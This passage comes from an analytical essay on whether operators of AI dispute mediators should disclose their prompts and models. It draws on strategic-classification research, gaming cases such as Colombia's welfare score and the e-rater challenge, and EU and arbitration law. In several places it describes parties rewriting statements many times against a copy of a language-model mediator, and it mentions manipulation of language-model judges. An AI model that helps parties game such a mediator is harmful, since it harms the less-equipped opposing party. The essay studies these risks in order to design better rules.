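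The contractor, who can learn from his other disputes, is like the well-connected borrower, and the café owner is like the borrower who guessed wrong. But Ghalme and colleagues' main argument for openness concerns the decider. An examiner who hides the mark can no longer predict what candidates will do, and so can't choose the right mark. When the researchers assumed that the decider knew exactly how people would guess, it could again learn a nearly optimal rule.

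### Partial disclosure

An operator can also disclose partial information about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which rules are possible and how likely each one is. The decider has already chosen a rule and may announce a set of possible rules, which must include the real one. People then rule out everything outside the set and act on the updated odds of the rules that remain.

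Suppose the examiner is stuck with a mark of 65, and candidates think that any mark from 50 to 90 is equally likely. There are three things the examiner could do:

- If the examiner stays silent, an extra point of coaching raises a candidate's chance of passing by one in 40 and costs a tenth of the benefit. Nobody buys any, and qualified candidates between 60 and 65 fail.
- If the examiner publishes the mark, everyone above 55 passes, including unqualified candidates between 55 and 60.
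- If the examiner announces that the mark is between 61 and 70, each point within that range raises the chance of passing by one in nine, which is worth more than it costs. Anyone who finds it worthwhile to start goes all the way to 70, and that is everyone above 60. There are no errors.

The vague announcement works better than both alternatives here only because the pass mark can't change. An examiner who could set the mark at 70 and publish it would get the same verdicts with the same burden on candidates.

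Cohen and colleagues give another example in which partial disclosure beats every rule that the decider could publish. In a version rescaled to an exam marked out of 100, only candidates with true scores of 95 or above deserve to pass, but each candidate would pay for up to 50 points of coaching to secure a pass. The best pass mark to publish is 100, and everyone above 50 still passes. Now suppose that the pass mark is 100 but candidates are 90% sure that it is 90, and the examiner confirms only that it is one of the two. A candidate on 80 pays for ten points of coaching to reach 90 and stops, because raising her chance from 90% to certainty would take ten more points and is worth only five to her. A candidate on 96 needs only four more points to reach 100, so she pays for them. As a result, everyone with a true score of 95 or above passes, and no one else does.

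However, everyone between 45 and 90 has paid for coaching and failed. The candidates already believed what was announced, so silence would have worked equally well. The result depends on people holding a convenient false belief, which anyone who took the exam twice would abandon.

Two of the results hold for any shared beliefs, as long as the mark is at least as high as the true standard. Full publication wrongly rejects the fewest qualified people of any possible announcement, and silence never accepts more unqualified people than full publication does. In a dispute where the claimant must meet a standard, disclosure would protect sound claims and secrecy would keep out unsound ones, so the choice would depend partly on which mistake is worse. The proofs assume that a single number captures how qualified someone is, that the cost of moving is proportional to the distance, and that everyone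 shares the same beliefs, which the decider knows. The shared-beliefs assumption is unlikely to hold in mediation between, say, a contractor and a café owner, who would probably start with different beliefs about the mediator.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) drops the assumption of shared beliefs. The decider again announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one, but people don't assign probabilities to them. They plan for the worst case and change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule in the set. In the paper's example, a firm says its interviews will test either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. A candidate who is good at one has to learn the other as well, and if that takes too much effort, she doesn't try.

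Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, in this model, leaving only the pass mark vague has the same effect as making every change harder, and can't raise the best accuracy the decider could reach. Being vague about which qualities count, and how much, can raise it. In a test on artificial data, a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time, and a published rule that allowed for gaming was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%.

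More vagueness isn't always better. Adding rules to a set never lowers the social burden. When the researchers let a program choose the real rule and the decoys together, the burden was lowest with a moderate number of rules. On employment records from Alabama, accuracy stopped improving well before the program reached the limit on vagueness. The researchers also assume that a regulator limits what the decider may announce, because an unrestricted decider could announce a rule and its exact opposite, leaving people unable to do anything useful in response. The simulated people in these experiments always planned for the worst, which a repeat player with good records would have no reason to do.

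An operator could apply the idea to an AI mediator by publishing three tested configurations and using one of them. The contractor would then want a statement that does well on all three. A phrase that works only because of a quirk in one model would be less useful to him, no matter how easily he can rewrite his statement.

### Revealing or hiding a random choice

If the operator draws one of the three configurations at random, it also has to decide whether to reveal the draw before or after the disputants present their cases. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, compared these two options for a decider who judges people one at a time and learns from its mistakes. Each person can present themselves in a limited number of alternative ways. An adversary chooses who comes next, knowing the probability of each rule but not which one was drawn.

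Regret is the number of mistakes the decider makes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight. If people see which rule the decider drew at random before they adapt, the decider can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of cases, so the average regret per case shrinks towards zero. If people see only the odds of each rule, and the draw happens after they have adapted, no method can guarantee this, and regret can grow in proportion to the number of cases. This limit holds even in a version where people can make one change for free.

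For example, suppose that a sound claim can go under any of five headings, that each of five rules accepts only its own heading, and that the mediator draws a rule at random. An honest claimant who knows which rule was drawn can pick the right heading and always win, but if she doesn't know, she wins one time in five. A claimant with a bad case that fits only one heading wins one time in five either way, so revealing the draw helps only the honest claimant.

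In Fenaux and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, the defender did best by keeping the draw secret. The attacker there always wanted a wrong answer, so anything he learned harmed the defender. Ahmadi and colleagues' decider also judges people who deserve to win and need to know how to show it, and disputes involve both these people and those who want a wrong answer. However, the result favouring openness depends on bad claimants having few ways to present themselves, and a party with a language model has thousands. If the operator revealed the draw before filing, the contractor could rehearse on that exact configuration.

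### What happens when changes cost almost nothing

In all of these models except the version with free changes, cost stops people from gaming the rule. The contractor needs only some computing time to try another hundred drafts. The table uses the exam example to show how the best published mark changes as coaching gets cheaper. Its first column gives the number of points a candidate can buy before the cost exceeds the value of a pass. That number was 10 in the original example.

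| Points a pass is worth | Best mark to publish | Unqualified people who pass, as a share of all candidates | Average cost to a qualified candidate, as a share of the value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 80 | 0% | 25% |
| 40 | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 100 | 10% | 40% |
| 80 | 100 | 40% | 25% |
| No limit (coaching is free) | None works | 60% | 0% |

At first the examiner can keep every verdict correct by raising the pass mark, though qualified candidates spend more and more on coaching. Once the pass mark reaches 100, it can't rise further and unqualified candidates start to pass. When a pass is worth 80 points, the examiner makes as many mistakes as by failing everyone. When coaching is free, everyone scores 100 and the scores carry no information, so Hardt and colleagues' answer to gaming fails completely. Hiding the pass mark wouldn't help either, because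 candidates can go straight to 100 without knowing what it is.

Rewriting a statement takes almost no effort, but it can raise a claim's score only so far. The limit depends on how strongly the mediator responds to wording (*σ* in the earlier selection formula). Suppose rewriting adds 10 points and no more, with no effort. If everyone rewrites, a mark of 70 again gives correct verdicts, this time without claimants spending effort to get them. If only some people rewrite, no mark is right for everyone. A mark of 70 wrongly rejects an honest claimant who files her first draft of a case worth 65, and a mark of 60 wrongly accepts a claimant who rewrites a case worth 52. If claimants could practise only on a surrogate, rewriting would add fewer points, and the operator would face a smaller version of the same problem.

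Some things remain hard to change even when the decision rule is public. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam, where a spammer can reword a message freely but can't remove the link to his malware without defeating the purpose of sending it. The contractor can describe the owner's text message however he likes, but he can't easily forge a signed change to the quote. An operator could therefore publish criteria that rest on signed documents and dated photographs with less risk than criteria that reward a clear and persuasive account.

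Publishing such criteria can also improve behaviour. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey, separates features that people can change only for show from features whose change makes them better qualified. A student who studies harder to meet an admission standard is not gaming it. If contractors know that the mediator looks for written approval of extra work, some will start asking for it, and there will be fewer disputes like this one. For that to happen, the criteria must be published before people sign contracts. Once the floor is down, the contractor can look for better evidence or write a better statement, but he can't get approval for work he has already done.

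### Two parties, disputed merits and a prompt

An examiner can raise the pass mark without affecting anyone else, but in a dispute, raising the bar for the claimant lowers it for the respondent. Suppose the contractor adds 10 points to his claim by rewriting it, and the café owner takes 10 points off it by rewriting her reply. If both rewrite, the effects cancel and the right mark is still 60. It is 70 if only he rewrites and 50 if only she does. The operator can't see who rewrote. It might guess that businesses rewrite more than customers, but the business isn't always the claimant, and a higher bar protects it when it is the respondent.

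The models also need a correct answer for each case. Podimata's framework starts with a true verdict for every person, which the decider wants to match. Without one, nobody can say how far to raise the mark or calculate the price of opacity, which is a difference between two error rates. The Prosper experiment treated the platform's own risk ratings as the truth. An operator could do the same with past awards, but it would then be measuring agreement with earlier arbitrators, including any bias they had. Even a panel of experienced arbitrators might split on disputes like the one over the floor.

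A prompt reveals less than a pass mark does. A candidate who reads "70" knows the whole rule, but models apply the same instruction differently, so a party who reads the mediator's prompt still has only a good but imperfect guess *f̂*. The exam showed how much a slightly optimistic guess can hurt. Suppose the café owner reads that extra work needs "written approval" and assumes her text message doesn't count. She may not explain what she meant by it. If the model accepts text messages as approval, she loses a case that she might have won with two more sentences. The contractor, who has run the same prompt on the same model, already knows how the model treats text messages.

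## What happened when other scoring rules were published or withheld?

In models of strategic classification, people adapt to the scoring rule by assumption. Colombia came close to testing that assumption on a real population in 1997, when its government explained a scoring formula to the local officials who collected the data for it.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia began rating households for welfare programmes in the early 1990s, under a system called SISBEN. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, schooling, family and income. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor), and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to interview people and processed the answers itself.

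*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the records show no clear jump in the number of people at the cutoff score of 47. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years.

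Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the score on file, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below 47. In a national survey from 1993, when nobody had a reason to lie, about half the population scored below 47.

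Other explanations don't fit well. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the resulting scores show no jump at 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, scored the same way, show none either, so the 1999 recession is an unlikely cause. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were close, but only in the six months before the vote. Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had altered scores, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget.

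Their case that the formula's release caused this rests mostly on timing, but people's understanding of how to qualify changed at about the same time. Many had believed that an interview was enough, and some mayors had responded by interviewing more households before elections. As people learned that they needed a low score, mayors had more reason to give them one. The pamphlet made cheating easier while demand for it was rising.

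Municipal staff had also been running the scoring program since the start. They could have found out by trial and error which answers brought a family under 47, much as the contractor could with a copy of the mediator, yet the jump appeared only after the pamphlet. Busy officials may have found a plain explanation of the weights more useful than a program they could experiment with. But the contractor's language model would do the experimenting for him, so he might find the copy more useful.

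In 2003 the government began a second census with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating their answers in that census too. They don't compare the amount of cheating in the two censuses, so secrecy may still have reduced it. But a family can guess that it should look poor without knowing the formula. Under the first census, there were stories of people hiding possessions and of borrowing and lending children.

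Nobody at a SISBEN interview had a reason to object to a low score, since the cost fell on a distant budget. The café owner, by contrast, pays for any exaggeration herself and can answer it. There is weak evidence from Colombia that this helps, as the jump was slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers. The 415,000 suspicious records would be harder to find today, because a language model could easily invent 45,000 different households.

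### Writers who set out to fool an essay grader

An essay grader resembles a mediator more closely than a poverty score does, because everything it reads was written by someone with a stake in the result. In 2001 Donald Powers and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, published a study that tried to fool the organisation's own scoring program, e-rater. They explained in detail to writing experts how e-rater marked essays, then invited them to write essays that it would mark too high or too low. Two trained readers marked the same essays, and the study measured e-rater's error as the difference between its marks and theirs.

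The writers were better at getting e-rater to score their essays too high than too low. One repeated the same few paragraphs many times and received the top mark. A human reader would notice the repetition immediately, and the GRE later used e-rater alongside a human marker. The AAA also pairs software with a person, but its arbitrator reviews a draft the software has already written, whereas a GRE marker reads the essay itself.

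The tricks worked because e-rater measured features that usually go with good writing, and the writers knew which ones. A language model would probably notice the repeated paragraphs. But the most successful manipulation in Li and colleagues' tests of language-model judges needed no knowledge of the judge's configuration, so secrecy might have protected e-rater better than it would protect an AI mediator.

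### A Kenyan experiment with a published formula

Neither Colombia nor the e-rater challenge had a comparison group that faced the same rule without knowing what it was. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) created one in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, such as how many calls and texts they made, but not what they said. It imitated the lending apps common in Kenya, which turn such data into a credit score. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people each week for using their phones like a particular type of person, such as a high earner.

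They first measured how easily the 1,557 participants could change each habit. In some weeks the app paid nothing extra, and in others it paid for one behaviour, for example three shillings a text. Suppose it pays *β* for each unit of a behaviour whose natural level is *x*, and that moving to *x*′ costs the person *c*(*x*′ − *x*)²/2. The person gains most by moving to

*x*′ = *x* + *β*/*c*.

The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives *c* as 0.035 for sending a text and 0.480 for making a call, with payments in US cents. If paid one cent for each text or call, a typical participant would therefore send about 29 extra texts a week but make only about two extra calls.

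An ordinary scoring rule ignores this reaction. If *y* is the payment a person ought to get, the ordinary rule picks the constant *α* and the weight *β* that minimise the average of (*y* − *α* − *βx*)². The manipulation-robust rule minimises the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*c*))²,

so it scores people on what they will do once they know the rule. With several behaviours, it moves weight away from those that are easy to fake, even when they were the best predictors beforehand.

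In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to be paid under an ordinary or a robust rule, and either to see that rule or not. Participants who didn't see the rule learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, then about $10, if the app guessed, say, that they were high earners. The others also got the formula in plain words. One such message offered 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent and another 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made. They could also use sliders to try different amounts of each behaviour and see the payment, which is close to having a practice copy.

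Disclosure reduced the performance of the ordinary rules by 23%. Robust rules, which were designed to anticipate manipulation, lost 9.3%, a loss about 59% smaller. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% range for that reduction runs from about 22% to 96%. Robust rules also performed almost as well as ordinary ones while secret. For the income rule, the typical error in the researchers' model was $3.57 with the ordinary version and $3.58 with the robust one while the rule was hidden. After publication, the figures were $3.88 and $3.59.

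The rules weren't very accurate to begin with. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reported that phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in people's income or test scores. A mediator has better evidence than how often someone texts. If its accuracy depended on signed documents, it would have more accuracy to lose in absolute terms, but a party could fake less of the evidence.

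Research from 2020 also found that when everyone can game a rule equally well, all their scores shift by the same amount and the rule predicts as well as before. The rule predicts less well when some people can game it more easily than others, and the most adept tenth of participants found gaming at least 2.5 times as easy as the least adept tenth did. The gap may be larger between the contractor, who has several invoices a year and a language model, and a café owner with one invoice.

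Björkegren and colleagues also simulated what happens when an operator refits a rule each time people learn to exploit it. The rule relied heavily on one easily faked behaviour. Its average squared error was 0.27 when nobody reacted and nearly 4,000 when people did. Refitting the rule to the new behaviour cut the error to 626, and a second refit cut it to 8.4. After a hundred rounds it was still 2.1, against 1.9 for the robust rule on the first attempt. They chose the example to make standard methods fail, so the size of the numbers means little. But an operator who rewrites the mediator's prompt after each exploit follows the same procedure, and real parties lose disputes during every round.

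An operator could copy the first stage of the Kenyan experiment before publishing anything. Testers would take finished files, change one thing at a time, such as the headings, the length of the statement or the number of exhibits, and record how much effort each change took and how it affected the proposal. That would show which easy changes matter. Reducing their influence would be harder than it was in Nairobi, because a language model has no single weight *β* for headings that the operator can lower. The operator would have to reword the instructions and test again, and Li and colleagues found that wording that protected one model could leave another exposed. Separate scoring rubrics, like those that check Adri's proposals, would be easier to adjust.

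### Bank stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has argued for keeping the full models it uses to test banks secret. Each year it estimates how the largest banks would fare in a hypothetical recession, and since 2020 the projected losses have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. In 2019 it agreed to publish more about its models, including the loss rates they produce for hypothetical loan portfolios, but withheld the full models. It argued that banks with the full models could rearrange their holdings to do better on the test without becoming any safer. If they all moved into assets for which the models projected low losses, it said, a single shock could also hurt them all at once.

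Banking trade groups and the US Chamber of Commerce sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it had to put its stress-test models and scenarios out for public comment. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to do so. The dispute has produced little evidence about whether disclosure leads banks to game the models, because banks had never had the full models.

The Fed's worry about everyone moving the same way also applies to any mediator that decides thousands of disputes. If every contractor files the itemised timeline that the system is known to reward, a customer who files without one may look worse than she would have before. But a bank has to buy and sell assets to improve its result on the Fed's test, which costs far more than rewording a statement.

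### Drivers who read the rule as text

SISBEN, e-rater and the Kenyan app all used formulas, whereas a disclosed system prompt is written in ordinary language, and parties will often ask a language model to interpret it. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated a similar case, in which ride-hailing drivers give an AI assistant the platform's explanation of its automated decisions. An EU directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of these decisions, how much each matters and how the worker's own behaviour affects the result.

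The simulation covered one day in Manhattan with 500 drivers and about 52,000 ride requests, drawn from taxi records of March 2016. A language model made each driver's choices, with instructions to maximise that driver's income. The platform could offer to pay idle drivers to move to another zone, and the drivers could accept, decline or move unpaid. One group of simulations used a reactive rule, which sends drivers to zones that have just lost requests. Another used an anticipatory rule, which forecasts demand and offers a move only when the expected commission exceeds the payment. In the disclosed version, the model also read six paragraphs of plain language with no formulas or numbers.

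| | Reactive, hidden | Reactive, disclosed | Anticipatory, hidden | Anticipatory, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid moves accepted, as a share of offers | 22% | 75% | 19% | 73% |
| Unpaid moves per driver | 8.9 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Payments for moves, per driver | $16.01 | $22.88 | $4.15 | $5.39 |
| Platform profit for the day | $148,040 | $142,620 | $150,960 | $151,290 |

Disclosure changed drivers' behaviour in nearly the same way under both rules, but it cost the platform 3.7% of its profit under the reactive rule and nothing under the anticipatory one. Before disclosure, drivers turned down most of the reactive rule's offers but often drove to the same places anyway, so the platform got much of the repositioning it wanted for free. Once they understood the rule, they accepted the payments. Nearly half of the extra payments came after 8 p.m., when the rule was still sending drivers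 to zones that had lost requests during the rush, though few new passengers were waiting by the time they arrived.

The platform lost money because drivers accepted what the rule offered, and Wang and Fielbaum saw little that resembled deliberate manipulation. Drivers learned from the disclosed text that a ride lost after they rejected it would count towards their zone's lost requests, and so could attract paid moves. They could have exploited this by rejecting rides, but rejections across the fleet fell from about 50 a day before disclosure to almost none afterwards. However, the simulated drivers had no memory of earlier days and could not coordinate, so the simulation is a poor test of what organised drivers might try.

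In the Manhattan simulations, every AI driver ran on the same inexpensive model, Jev. Wang and Fielbaum also compared Jev with Claude Haiku 5.5 in a smaller version with ten drivers. Both models answered every question about the rules correctly, but disclosing the reactive rule lowered the platform's profit from 17.8 to 15.1 units with Jev and raised it from 14.0 to 20.7 with Haiku. Profit rose with Haiku because its drivers had been making too many unpaid trips and stayed put more often once they learned the rule. An operator who simulates parties to see whether disclosure is safe would need to try several models, because the parties will choose their own.

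Some of the Manhattan runs mixed AI drivers with drivers who simply followed the platform's instructions, which is closer to a dispute between a contractor with good tools and a customer without them. Before the reactive rule was disclosed, each of 100 AI drivers earned about $21 more a day than if everyone had complied, while each of the other 400 drivers earned $4.50 less. After disclosure, the AI drivers' gain fell to about $7 and the others' loss to $2.70. With 250 AI drivers, however, disclosure made the obedient drivers slightly worse off, so the narrowing isn't reliable. In both fleets, the AI drivers already had an advantage before the rule was disclosed.

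### What changed in each case

In Colombia and in the e-rater challenge, people who knew the rule changed only what was scored, without making the families poorer or the essays better. The Kenyan participants spent time and money changing their real behaviour, but sending more texts did not make them richer. The drivers' case is different because the platform's goal depended on where they went, so when disclosure changed their choices, it also changed the result the platform was trying to achieve.

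The floor dispute is closest to the Colombian case, because the work is done and the contractor can change only his account of it and his choice of exhibits. Criteria published before anyone signs a contract could change how contractors behave, as disclosure changed the drivers' behaviour, and the change could be harmful, as it was under the reactive rule. If the mediator favours contractors who gave written notice of extra work, some may send notices for even trivial extras, and customers will stop reading them. An operator would want a criterion that it would be happy for everyone to follow to the letter, as the platform was with its anticipatory rule.

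People also exploited the rules of several of these systems while the rules were secret, as in the second Colombian census. Björkegren and colleagues report that gaming had become common among borrowers from real lending apps, who learned what raised their credit limits. Wang and Fielbaum cite research on Uber drivers who work out hidden rules from their effects and share what they learn, and on drivers who log off together to push up fares. Another study they cite found unusual shortages of drivers linked to dynamic pricing at 137 locations around the world. Borrowers and drivers encounter the same rule repeatedly and can talk to each other, as can parties who use the same mediator repeatedly.

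The Kenyan experiment still gives secrecy some support. The researchers never gave participants a hidden rule for an outcome once they had seen its formula, so participants had little chance to learn. Under those conditions, hiding the ordinary rule worked better than publishing even the robust one, which lost 9.3%. A mediator's operator could expect a similar benefit only against parties who can't learn from repeated cases.

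## Do law and arbitration rules accept gaming as a reason for secrecy?

Some laws accept the fear of gaming as a reason for secrecy. Under exemption 7(E) of the US Freedom of Information Act, agencies may withhold law-enforcement techniques if releasing them could reasonably be expected to help people evade the law. The Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula it uses to score tax returns for audit, as well as the scores. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, note that judges have agreed that releasing the scores could help people avoid an audit.

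Those rules protect an agency that is looking for people who hide from it. In a dispute, both parties have come forward, and one may lose money because the other gamed the system. No general law protects an AI mediator's secrecy on the ground that disclosure would allow gaming, and two European courts have been sceptical of secret scoring.

### Two rulings on secret scoring

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It linked records from several public bodies and applied a risk model to flag people for investigation. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued. The state refused to reveal the model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour.

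In its judgment of 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not decide whether the fear of gaming was justified. The state described the model as a simple decision tree but gave even the judges no way to verify this. People flagged by the system could hardly defend themselves. The court held that the legislation breached the right to private life because it provided neither insight into the model nor safeguards to compensate for the secrecy.

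The state lost after hiding the model from everyone, including the court. An operator that hides its configuration from the parties but lets an independent body examine it would be in a better position. The ruling also concerns a government's intrusion into private life, so it would not directly bind a private mediator that two businesses chose.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union case, the defence was trade secrecy, not gaming. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court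 ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided Dun & Bradstreet had already complied.

She went to a second Austrian court, which appointed an expert to list what she should receive. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert added the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. She could have used all this to work out the score of any imaginary applicant, so the expert's list was close to a practice copy.

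The Court of Justice instead held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The law firm CMS, in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), summarized the judgment as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step does not meet this standard, because few people could understand either. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed her result.

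The company also cannot decide for itself that a trade secret excuses it from disclosure. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat a request for access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

Explaining what would have changed the result can also help people game a system. The contractor might learn, for instance, that his text message would have counted for more under another heading. The operator of a language model usually doesn't know which such details mattered, and the explanation the model generates may not match what produced its answer.

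The GDPR right belongs to individuals, not companies, and covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A mediator's proposal has no legal effect until both sides accept it, and a human arbitrator signs the AAA's awards. In an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A party could argue the same about an AI's draft award, but would need to show how heavily the arbitrator relied on it, and the AAA does not let parties see the drafts.

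### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes as high-risk any AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, or that is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. A recital narrows the second group to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI arbitrator fits that description. A mediator like Adri is harder to classify, because its proposals are not binding but a settlement based on them is. An operator might also rely on Article 6, which exempts some tools that only do preparatory work.

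Under the EU AI Act, different people receive different information about high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the company that builds the system to give whoever runs it instructions covering its accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The builder must also enter those instructions in a public EU database, with a short description of the system's operating logic. Article 26 requires whoever runs the system to tell people that it makes or assists decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person harmed by the decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

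None of these articles entitles a disputant to see the system prompt. The database entry identifies the product but does not necessarily reveal which language model it uses. Regulators can demand much more, but they must protect trade secrets.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For now, Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. A café owner in Vienna could expect an explanation of an AI-assisted award from December 2027, while one in the United States would have to rely on her contract and on professional guidance.

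### Arbitration's own rules

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London, updated its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* in September 2025. Any applicable law or institutional rule overrides it, and it applies in a case only if the parties or the arbitrators adopt it. The guideline includes a model agreement and a model procedural order for adopting it.

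Ciarb advises arbitrators to consult the parties before using any AI tool and not to use one if the parties disagree about it. It also advises against giving AI tasks such as legal analysis or applying the law to the facts if this could influence a decision. An arbitrator who followed that advice could not use the AAA's AI Arbitrator, since it analyses the issues and drafts the award.

The longer version of the model order covers "High Risk" uses, which include any that could introduce a non-human influence on the award. Before such a use, the arbitrators must describe it and name the tool. The parties then have 14 days to comment in writing and can ask for a hearing. If the arbitrators don't issue a decision within 14 days of the hearing, they may not go ahead with the use. The café owner would learn the product's name, but the order does not mention its version or prompt.

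The model agreement requires parties to disclose more than arbitrators do. A party that plans to use an AI tool must name the tool and its version. If the arbitrators ask, the party must also disclose its prompts so that they can reproduce the output. Arbitrators who plan to use a tool need only disclose in advance that they will use one.

Ciarb has rules that bear on offline optimization, but none that address it directly. Under the agreement, parties may not use AI to produce output that could mislead the arbitrators, including inaccurate output obtained through "prompts aimed at obtaining a desired outcome". The contractor certainly wants a particular outcome from the hundredth draft, but every sentence in it may be accurate. Ciarb also tells arbitrators not to regulate a party's private use of AI unless it interferes with the integrity of the proceedings, and it lists predicting the likely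 response to an argument among AI's benefits. It would therefore probably allow most rehearsal.

The AAA's principles for AI in dispute resolution include explainability and transparency, but the AAA has not required anyone to name a model or show a prompt. Its AI arbitration rules bind parties who accept them and cover the steps that use the software.

California's Senate Bill 574, in the version the state Senate passed in January 2026, would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. The ban on delegation could affect the AAA's system more than any disclosure rule would, if drafting an award for a human to revise counts as delegation. The bill would not require arbitrators to name the model they use.

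| Rule | Force | Is AI involved? | Which model? | What is the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Binding now, for solely automated decisions about people | Yes | No | No, but the principles applied |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 | Yes | Product name only | No, but the main elements of the decision |
| Ciarb | Guidance unless adopted in the case | Yes | Product name for high-risk uses | Only the parties' own prompts |
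| AAA rules and principles | The rules bind parties who agree to them | Yes | No | No |
| California SB 574, Senate version | A bill | For information from outside the record | No | No |

### When is adapting to a rule gaming?

An operator can therefore withhold the prompt almost everywhere, and few of these rules would help a court or regulator judge whether its reason for doing so is a good one. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, and Katherine Strandburg, of New York University, have tried to supply a test. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, likewise treat only undeserved wins as gaming, which leaves out people who use what they know about a rule to become better qualified or to correct a mistake the system would have made about them. Disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions all hold:

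1. The decision rests on a loose proxy, meaning an imperfect stand-in for what the decider wants to know.
2. The disclosed information concerns something people can change.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them more deserving or showing more accurately what they deserve.

They give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone would do that just to get the job. If it accepts a single stint of ten hours, anyone can qualify, but that rule would be a poor test of devotion even if nobody gamed it.

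Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is a narrower danger than deciders claim, but an AI mediator meets their conditions for that danger more easily than most of the systems they discuss. Its proxy for the merits is loose, since Suttle and Lillis found that the order of the two sides alone can change a model's verdict, and the contractor can reword a statement with almost no effort. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a complex system is hard to game because people can't tell which combination of changes would help, but a party with a practice copy of the mediator can find out by testing them.

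They list the system's objectives, training data and model type among the things people can't game, because the designer controls them. If the mediator is built on a public model, the model's exact name is an exception, because the contractor could use it to rent the same model. The rest of the argument is stronger, especially for criteria based on signed documents.

### Whose interests does secrecy serve?

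Cofone and Strandburg's main objection to secrecy is about the decider. They see what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but knows more and has interests of their own. A decider may spend less on accuracy because outsiders can't see how much better it could have done. It may also work hardest to avoid the mistakes that people will blame it for. For instance, police departments that buy crime-prediction software complain when it misses a crime but not when it flags an innocent person.

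Secrecy hides these choices, but a decider is unlikely to give that as its reason for wanting secrecy. It will more likely cite gaming or trade secrets, which are sometimes real concerns. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg recalls suspecting that "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy or how hard an algorithm really is to explain.

The operator of an AI mediator has such a conflict of interest. A company with hundreds of disputes a year will notice if it loses too many, and it can name another provider in its contracts. The café owner won't notice a pattern, and she probably won't use the mediator again. Even if nobody at the operator intends bias, complaints and lost business will push it to first correct the errors that hurt large customers.

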